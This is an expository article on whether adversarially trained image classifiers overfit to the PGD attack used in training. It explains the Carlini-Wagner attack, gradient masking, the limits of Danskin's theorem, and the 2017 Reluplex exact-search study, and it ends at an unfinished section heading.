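# Do adversarial defences overfit to the attack they are trained on? Madry-style training and the Carlini-Wagner attack

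## Adversarial training, the two attacks and the meaning of overfitting

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm changes each input slightly to provoke a wrong answer, and the classifier learns from the changed input paired with the correct label. Much of the research concerns images, where the changes can be too small for a person to see. Many attack algorithms exist, but a classifier usually trains against only one. It may become resistant to small changes in general, or it may overfit to the attack, which means that it resists only the changes this algorithm tends to find and a different algorithm will still fool it.

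The two attacks most relevant to this question are projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner (CW). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers on the output of PGD, and their recipe became the usual form of adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had published CW, which has a different design, a year earlier in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network by the Mądry recipe and used CW as the first stage of a test for overfitting.

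### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known picture of one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. The pattern moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

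A greyscale image is a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and researchers use a norm to measure the size of a change to that list. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each of these three norms. Carlini, Katz and colleagues also used L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

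The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Brightening four pixels by 0.5 gives an L2 distance of 1 and an L-infinity distance of 0.5. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The four-pixel change is therefore smaller in L2 but five times as large in L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm comes closest to human perception and regard none of them as perfect.

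The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed a change of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST budget is proportionally much larger, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, note that people read the altered digits without difficulty. If an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the digit.

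All the attacks below use the network's gradients, so they assume the attacker has the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as conservative and realistic, because an attacker without the weights can often train a substitute network, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of the input x. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at x with the worst loss an attacker could cause near x:

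min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, S is the set of all changes within the budget, and E is the average over the data.

The inner maximum holds the weights fixed and searches S for the change that increases the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It takes a batch of images, attacks each one using the network's current weights, and then makes an ordinary gradient update as if the altered images were the training data. It must run the attack again for each new batch because the weights have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network.

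Such an update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst δ changes when the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold here, because common network components have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate worst case. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training, which they take as evidence that the update works. But they measured the loss on examples found by PGD, so its fall cannot rule out overfitting to PGD.

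The objective is attractive because it covers a set of changes without depending on a particular algorithm. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change within the budget can produce a large loss on that image, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. But training uses only the change that its own attack found, and the loss at that change could be well below the true maximum. The guarantee therefore depends on how close the inner search gets to that maximum.

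### FGSM: one step

The cheapest inner search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, positive where brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every pixel up or down by the full ε.

The formula relies on networks being almost linear close to an input. If a score is exactly linear, the sign rule gives the largest increase that an L-infinity budget permits. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε · m · n. For example, with 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05, it rises by 9.8, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. FGSM therefore finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. For a deep network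 it is an approximation, which can become less accurate as ε grows because the loss has more room to curve.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on FGSM examples, regenerating them against the current weights and counting clean and altered images equally in the loss. On MNIST, this training cut their type of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel one another out, so they are rarely harmful, and finding changes worth training on takes a search. These error rates are all against FGSM itself, so they don't show how the trained network would perform against a better search. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

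### PGD: many steps from a random start

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Mądry and colleagues run it in training as follows.

1. Pick a starting point x₀ at random among the inputs within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the budget.
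4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train on the final point.

Steps 2 and 3 together give the update formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Π stands for the projection back into the permitted region, which for L-infinity means clipping each pixel separately. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from treating the climb as a descent on the loss with its sign flipped.)

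With a budget of 0.3, an MNIST pixel with an original value of 0.50 can end anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. If the random start puts it at 0.65 and its gradient stays positive, fifteen steps of 0.01 carry it to 0.80, and the projection holds it there. If the gradient's sign flips on the way because the other 783 pixels have changed, the pixel moves back down. FGSM would have set the pixel's final value from one gradient, taken at the original image.

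On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 attack steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale. Each image gets a new random start every time it reappears in training, so they saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

The random start distinguishes this attack from the older basic iterative method, which begins at the unaltered image. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, say that the random start makes the attack stronger and the defence trained on it more successful. They note that in earlier work by Kurakin, training without this noise did not make models robust to a wide variety of attacks. Carlini and colleagues treat the two attacks as one and write the formula without a random start. They also use α for the budget and ε for the step size, the reverse of Mądry and colleagues' usage.

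### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the shortest distance to a wrong label

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried. These examples had existed all along, but distillation had stopped several older attacks from finding them. It had made the network's internal scores roughly a hundred times larger, so the gradients those attacks followed rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic.

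The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

D is the distance in the chosen norm and C is the label the network assigns. The condition on the label is hard for an optimiser to work with, since a label jumps from one class to another and gives no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore turn it into a penalty f and minimise a sum:

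distance + c · f(x′), where x′ = x + δ and f(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ for any class i other than t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the last layer turns the scores into probabilities. The penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class leads the target class. For an image of a 7 with target label 1, the penalty is 3 if the score for 7 is 9 and the score for 1 is 6. When the score for 1 catches up, the penalty reaches 0 and, with κ at its usual setting of 0, falls no further. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, explains that only the distance term then remains, and the attack works directly on bringing the altered image closer to the original. Raising κ makes the attack seek a larger lead for the target class, so the network misclassifies the image with more confidence.

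The constant c sets the weight of the penalty for missing the target label relative to the distance from the original image. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image. If it is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary to reach the target label. In a trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found examples further from the original. The algorithm uses a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. When Carlini and Wagner compared candidate penalties, they ran 20 rounds of this search for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by optimising an unconstrained variable w and setting each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1).

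Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. The best produced examples about three times closer to the original than the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally train on and that PGD normally maximises. They attribute cross-entropy's poor result to its gradient, which is very small near the original image and grows very fast towards the adversarial one, so no single value of c works throughout the search. PGD has no c to set and discards the size of the gradient at every step, so the result does not show that PGD uses a poor loss.

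L-infinity needed a separate version of the attack. Only the largest change to any pixel counts towards that distance, so plain gradient descent can oscillate, shrinking the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit beneath it. With randomly chosen target labels on MNIST, this version succeeded on every image at an average distance of 0.16. An iterated form of FGSM also succeeded on every image, at 0.19, while one-step FGSM reached the target label on only 42%. The advantage over iterated FGSM is modest, and on CIFAR-10, with the easiest target label for each image, iterated FGSM had a slightly smaller average distance.

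The CW attack is not guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example, because it uses gradient descent on a non-convex objective and can settle in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by starting from several random points near the image.

### Fixed budget or smallest distance

PGD raises the network's loss as far as it can within a fixed perturbation budget ε, whereas the CW attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. On a test set, PGD therefore gives an accuracy, such as the share of images the network still classifies correctly at ε = 0.3, while CW gives a distance for each image and needs no budget. PGD also keeps perturbing the image after the predicted label has changed, because the loss can still rise, whereas a CW example lies just across the boundary between two labels.

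A minimum-distance result can be converted into a fixed-budget result, and vice versa, with some work. Counting the images with a CW distance of 0.3 or less gives the number that can be attacked successfully within that budget. Running a fixed-budget attack at a range of budgets and keeping the smallest that succeeds gives a distance, and Carlini and Wagner did this with the gradient-sign attacks to compare them with their own. A fixed budget suits adversarial training because the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' objective is a fixed-budget problem. Fixed-budget attacks also take less computation. Carlini and Wagner put their attack at about ten times slower than iterated FGSM.

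Some evaluations combine the two attacks, which makes the literature confusing. When Mądry and colleagues list a result under "CW", they mean that they used PGD to optimise the CW loss on class scores within the fixed perturbation budget. Unlike the CW attack, this procedure does not minimise the distance from the original input, so a network that withstands it may still fail against the CW attack.

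The starting points are also easy to confuse. For each training example, Mądry and colleagues start their search for an adversarial example at a random point within the budget, and they don't use the CW attack in training. In their 2017 test, Carlini and colleagues ran the CW attack on networks that were already trained. They then used the adversarial example it found as the starting point for an exact search for the nearest possible one, using a verification program called Reluplex.

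### What counts as overfitting to the attack

Carlini and colleagues define attack overfitting as when a trained network scores well against the attack used in training but badly against other attacks. For a fair comparison, the attacks must share a norm and a perturbation budget. Otherwise, the network may score badly against another attack only because that attack was allowed to change the input more.

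For any network and budget, the true worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy against any one attack is at least this high, because every adversarial example the attack finds is real but it may miss others. Similarly, the nearest adversarial example an attack finds is never closer than the nearest one that exists. A defence that has overfitted looks good because the attack used in training now misses many adversarial examples.

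Mądry and colleagues cite a case that shows how far measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image grey.

Gradient attacks miss the nearest adversarial example even on networks that have had no adversarial training. A gap between the distance to the example an attack finds and the distance to the nearest one is therefore evidence of overfitting only if adversarial training widens it. Carlini and colleagues compared this gap for the CW attack with and without adversarial training and found that the training did not widen it.

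In this field, "overfitting" can also mean that a network fits its training images too closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and found that the error rate on attacked test images dropped to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Stopping at the best point avoided this rise in error and brought plain PGD training level with newer methods that had been presented as improvements on it.

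They call this robust overfitting. The damage appears on new images even though training and testing both use PGD. Early stopping may cure it and still leave a network that has overfitted to PGD. A network that has trained for too long may also do worse against every attack, including PGD, which does not fit Carlini and colleagues' definition.

The definition of overfitting also excludes a network whose robustness is confined to one type of change. Training against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 does not cover an attacker who brightens four pixels by 0.5, even though that change is small in L2. A network that fails against this attacker does so outside its training budget. The fault, if it is one, lies in the set S that the trainers chose, and the failure is not evidence that PGD searched S badly.

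## Theory: why training against one search method can reward making it fail

The argument for expecting an adversarially trained network to overfit to its attack has three premises.

1. The attack's change lies within the budget, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst-case loss.
2. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss that the attack finds.
3. The weights also affect how well the attack searches, because the attack follows the network's own gradients.

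The attack gap is the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst case:

loss found by the attack = true worst-case loss − attack gap

Training can therefore lower the measured loss in two ways. It can lower the worst-case loss, which is what the defender wants, or widen the gap, which leaves the network as easy to fool as before. The training log looks the same either way. Premises 1 and 2 describe the method. Premise 3 would fail for an attack that ignored the weights, and an attack that always found the exact maximum would have no gap to widen.

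### A ripple that misleads one gradient step

A simple example is an image with one pixel, two possible labels and a budget of 0.3. The lead here is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The network misclassifies the image when the lead is positive, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^lead).

Suppose the lead is −2 + 10δ, where δ is the change to the pixel. The unaltered image has a lead of −2 and a loss of 0.13. Brightening the pixel by 0.3 raises the lead to 1 and the loss to 1.31, so the network gets the label wrong. Darkening it by 0.3 cuts the loss to 0.007. The slope of the loss is positive at the original image, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.3 and reaches the worst case.

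Now suppose the weights change so that the lead zigzags close to the original pixel value and stays the same everywhere else.

| Change to the pixel | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead without ripple | −5.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Lead with ripple | −5.0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.8 | 1.0 |

The ripple never changes the lead by more than 0.2, but it reverses the slope at the original image. FGSM now darkens the pixel, so the measured loss falls from 1.31 to 0.007, but brightening the pixel by 0.3 fools the network exactly as before.

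Attacks that lower the loss also occur in real networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the examples they produce "abnormal adversarial examples" and reports a few of them in networks trained on a one-step attack, before those networks lose their robustness to multi-step attacks. The number of abnormal examples changes sharply when that robustness begins to collapse.

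It is harder to make PGD fail. With steps of 0.01 and no random start, it would climb the small peak at −0.01 and stay there. With a random start, it reaches the worst case whenever it begins to the right of 0.01, which happens 48% of the time. Five restarts would all miss it only about 4% of the time. Over repeated passes through the data, PGD training would soon find the high loss and begin to lower it. For PGD to keep missing a maximum, the weights would have to make the search fail from almost every starting point.

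### Gradient masking and the degenerate minimum

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. The ripple does this by pointing the gradient the wrong way, while defensive distillation did it by making the gradients round to zero.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argue that one-step adversarial training can produce masking. They replace the inner maximum with FGSM's output and observe that, for a sufficiently flexible family of networks, the new objective has at least two very different global minima. One is a robust network, for which no change within the budget causes a high loss. The other, which they call degenerate, is a network whose loss curves so sharply near each image that a linear approximation fails, so FGSM finds a weak change even though harmful ones exist. The training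 loss is close to zero at both minima, so minimising it does not favour the robust network.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training attack took one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss this attack reached with the loss an iterative attack reached, which stood in for the unknown maximum. On average, the one-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradients were less useful even though they were larger, with an average size of 0.17 against 0.10 on the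 ordinary network.

Masking can also make an attacker with less information more successful. The trained network's error rate was 26.6% under one-step changes computed from its own gradients, and 36.3% under those computed on an undefended network, Inception v4.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a network learns when it overfits to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure at large budgets to the narrow range of examples FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a related account, in which the network relies too heavily on trigger-like features, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to a hidden mark. Tramèr and colleagues think the examples themselves also become weaker. Examples built on the adversarially trained network gave Inception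 v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the ordinary Inception v3. These explanations are compatible, because a network could both recognise the attack's output and weaken it.

Their remedy removes premise 3 by adding adversarial examples computed on other networks. Those networks have fixed weights, so the network in training cannot weaken the examples. Their theorem limits the error against a future attacker who cannot see the weights, if that attacker is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The theorem does not cover the worst case within the budget.

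### Whether training moves towards the degenerate minimum

A degenerate minimum can exist without training reaching it. Each update treats the adversarial image as fixed data, so it accounts for how the weights affect the loss at that image, but not for how they affect which image the attack finds next. The update therefore doesn't directly reward making the attack fail, and the gap widens only as a side effect.

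Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how the training loss changes during such a collapse. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM until it lost its robustness to PGD, and kept a running average of its weights, which stayed robust for longer. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no better at the collapsed weights than at the robust ones, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under ten-step PGD.

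This suggests that the worst-case loss and the attack gap grew together and roughly cancelled out. Pan concludes that the weights drift because the training loss barely penalises the movement. This is a weaker claim than that training rewards masking, and it is consistent with an update that does not account for the attack's response. But Pan also finds that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, so something other than chance also pushes the weights in that direction, though the experiment does not identify it.

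### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Danskin's theorem, with which Mądry and colleagues justify treating the adversarial image as fixed, gives the slope of the worst-case loss. For one image, let φ(θ) be the largest loss over the permitted set S. Assume that S is closed and bounded, and that the loss has a gradient in the weights that varies continuously with both the weights and the change δ. If the weights move in a direction h, the slope of φ is

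φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S* of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

S* is the set of all changes that reach the maximum. When there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at that change. The worst change may move as the weights do, but this does not affect the gradient at the current weights.

They use the theorem to derive a stronger result, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. They show that φ rises along the gradient and infer that it falls in the opposite direction. This inference fails when several changes tie for the maximum, because φ can then have a kink and rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identifies the error and gives a counterexample.

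Slides by Cevher, who co-wrote *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give an example with one weight. The loss is θ · δ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves θ to −0.1. The loss at δ = 1 falls to −0.1, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 0.1, so the worst-case loss increases from 0 to 0.1. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but does not prevent it.

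Ties or near-ties may be common in practice. Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starts end at input changes that are far apart but have similar losses. To handle this, Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients from several adversarial examples into one update. In the one-weight example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 cancel, and θ stays at 0, its best value. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs. PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this.

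The damage from a tie is also limited if the attack keeps finding the true maximum. At θ = −0.1, an exact attack returns δ = −1, and the next update takes θ back to 0. If the attack instead returned δ = 1 every time, ten updates would take θ from 0 to −1. The measured loss would then be −1 and the worst-case loss 1, and the gap between them would grow with every update. Missing the maximum therefore harms adversarial training more than having several maxima.

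When PGD finds only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues restrict S to a smaller region S′ in which that maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to S′. But S′ could be a small neighbourhood of that maximum, and progress there does not imply progress in the rest of S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice.

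The loss has kinks wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points occupy no volume, so training should never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows such kinks but still needs at least one exact maximiser. Its example is a single ReLU unit with loss max(θx′, 0)², where x′ lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, with a loss of 1. At x′ = 0 the slope is zero, so a gradient search that starts there does not move. The gradient for the weight is also zero at that input, so training stops with the worst-case loss still at 1.

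Stronger results are available for simpler models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial logistic regression with an L-infinity budget. This problem is convex, and the training updates follow a subgradient (a generalised gradient) of the true worst-case loss. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation here, so training cannot create a gap between the loss under FGSM and the worst-case loss.

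### An exact maximum of the wrong loss

Even an exact search can miss an adversarial example if it maximises cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show this with two possible outputs. With ten classes, suppose one permitted change gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network is still right, with a loss of 2.21. Another permitted change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the network wrong but gives a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the first change, which doesn't fool the network.

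Robey and colleagues conclude that training on cross-entropy in this way "voids all guarantees" of robustness, which is too strong when the worst-case loss is small. If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every permitted change, so the network cannot misclassify the image. Their objection matters more on CIFAR-10, where the network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified more than half of the attacked test images and so had a high loss on many of them.

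They call their alternative a non-zero-sum game because the attacker and the defender have different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. For each wrong class, the attacker finds the change to the input that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the change with the largest difference. An adversarial example exists if and only if this largest difference is positive. The CW loss uses the same kind of score difference.

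This reformulation corrects the attacker's objective, but the search still follows gradients and can stop at a local maximum. In their tests, the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 45.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of the new attack. At the end of training, PGD was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 39.5% under PGD and 40.2% under the new attack. The choice of loss therefore made a difference of about two percentage points at most, far less than the ripple example might suggest.

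### The restart experiment and the first-order conjecture

The main evidence that PGD's gap is small comes from Mądry and colleagues, who studied the inner maximisation directly. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until each run's loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

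The runs ended at different points. The distances between these endpoints were close to those between random points in the permitted region, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. On the line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss seemed to have many separate peaks of similar height, so it made little difference which one PGD reached.

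From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack (one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input) will find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all such attacks. They compare this to modern cryptography, which assumes that attackers have limited computing time. If the conjecture is right, a defence may still be useful even if some adversarial examples remain, since attackers who rely on gradients will struggle to find them.

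The experiment is good evidence against a crude failure such as the ripple, which random starts would expose. It also shows that the gradients led PGD to losses well above those at random points. But all 100,000 runs used the same gradients and the same update rule, so they would all miss any peak that this method cannot find. If the trained network's gradients led every run towards low peaks and away from a high one, the final losses would cluster just as tightly. The final losses are lower after adversarial training, but this could mean either that the worst-case loss fell or that PGD now falls further short of it.

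Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger values could exist. In high dimensions, a maximum can be hard to find from random starts even if PGD can reach it from a wide range of values in each dimension. Suppose PGD reaches a certain maximum only if each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels starts within a particular 98% of its permitted range. The chance of a suitable random start is 0.98^784, or about 1 in 7.6 million. Even with 100,000 starts, there is about a 99% chance that none reaches that maximum.

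Five images are also too few to reveal a problem that affects a small share of the test set. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell from 93.2% under one 40-step PGD run to 90.4% with 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps. So for 2.8% of the images, the attack's success depended on the starting point. Five images picked at random would include none of these about 87% of the time.

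A different search method can find adversarial examples that the first one missed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports that different losses and solvers produce different patterns of change to the input, and that combining several methods can give a lower accuracy than any one of them alone. A method can prove that no permitted change gives a higher loss only if it accounts for all of them, including those that cannot be reached by following a gradient.

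## The 2017 test: an exact search started from the Carlini-Wagner attack

An exact verifier accounts for every permitted change to an input, so given enough time it either finds an adversarial example within a chosen distance or proves that none exists. Carlini and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to find the minimal adversarial distance, which is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. The attack gap for the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) is how much further than this minimum the example it found was from the image. Overfitting should widen this gap.

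### The networks and the ninety cases

The test used two MNIST networks with the same design, one trained normally and the other, called "hardened", trained adversarially by the Mądry recipe. Each has three hidden layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, of which 18,816 (784 × 24) connect the pixels to the first layer. The networks had to be this small because verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred neurons.

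The test used ten images from the MNIST test set, one of each digit. Each image had nine wrong labels as targets, which gives 90 cases. The goal in each case was to find the smallest change to the image that makes the network assign the target label. This was done on both networks and in two norms, L-infinity and L1, for a total of 360 searches.

Each search targets a specific wrong label, so the study's average distances are larger than they would be for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. Such an attacker needs only the smallest of the nine distances for each image. For example, a 4 may need only a small change to be classified as a 9 but a large one to be classified as a 0, and the averages include both distances.

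### Reluplex and the halving search

The hidden neurons are ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If we knew which units were on and which were off, the network would be a linear function, and the search for an adversarial example would be a linear program, which computers solve routinely. But 72 units have 2^72 on-off patterns, about 4.7 × 10^21, far too many to try one at a time.

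Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU units. It takes a set of linear equations and ReLU constraints that describe the network, the image and a distance d. It then either proves that no input within d of the image receives the target label or returns one that does. It always finishes with a correct answer, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

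Reluplex answers a yes-or-no question about one distance. To find the smallest distance, Carlini and colleagues asked it repeatedly.

1. Run the CW attack on the image. The distance to its adversarial example is the upper bound, since an example at that distance certainly exists.
2. Set the lower bound to zero.
3. Ask Reluplex whether an adversarial example exists within the midpoint of the two bounds.
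4. If it returns one, lower the upper bound. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower bound to the midpoint.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the bounds are less than 0.001 apart.

Suppose CW finds an example at a distance of 0.20, but the nearest one is at 0.14. Reluplex first proves that there is no example within 0.10. It then finds one within 0.15 and proves that there is none within 0.125. After eight checks, the bounds are less than 0.001 apart and the search stops. CW's example was 0.06 farther away than the nearest one, which is 30% of the distance CW found.

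The available version of Reluplex could measure only L-infinity distances. L1 is a sum of absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues expressed each absolute value using a ReLU, for example |a| = ReLU(2a) − a. This adds one ReLU constraint per pixel, 784 in all, to a network with only 72 hidden units. L1 distances are also larger, so the search needs more halvings. Starting from the average CW distance on the normal network, it takes 13 halvings in L1 and 6 in L-infinity to get below 0.001.

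*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls the whole procedure the "ground truth attack" and describes it as the first serious attempt to calculate a classifier's exact robustness. It counts as an attack because it returns adversarial examples, but it is far too slow to use in training.

### The distances

Many searches ran out of time, and for these Carlini and colleagues recorded the closest adversarial example found. They report their main results in one row for the searches that finished and another for all 90.

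| Network and norm | Cases | Mean CW distance | Mean distance after exact search | Mean improvement on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, L-infinity | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal, L-infinity | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Hardened, L-infinity | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Hardened, L-infinity | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Normal, L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
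| Normal, L1 | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Hardened, L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Hardened, L1 | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

Only six L1 searches finished on the normal network, so the assessment of the defence excludes L1. In L-infinity, 35 of the 90 cases finished on both networks, so the two networks can be compared directly on those cases.

| Network (35 shared cases, L-infinity) | Mean CW distance | Mean minimal distance | Mean improvement on CW |
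|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Hardened | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

Adversarial training raised the mean minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, about 4.2 times. (Carlini and colleagues write that it improved the distance by 423%, but 423% is the ratio of the new distance to the old one. The increase is 323%.)

The percentages in the last column do not follow from the distances beside them. Going from 0.042 to 0.039 is an improvement of about 7%, but the table gives 12.3%, and rounding does not explain the difference. The mismatch is larger in the six L1 cases, where going from 1.94 to 1.731 is an improvement of 11% and the table gives 34.9%. The percentages are probably averages of the improvement in each case, which give small distances as much weight as large ones. Suppose CW finds the nearest adversarial example in one case, at 0.10, and in another stops at 0.02 when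 the nearest is at 0.015. The improvements are 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%, but the mean distance falls only from 0.060 to 0.0575, or 4%.

### Why a similar gap counts against overfitting

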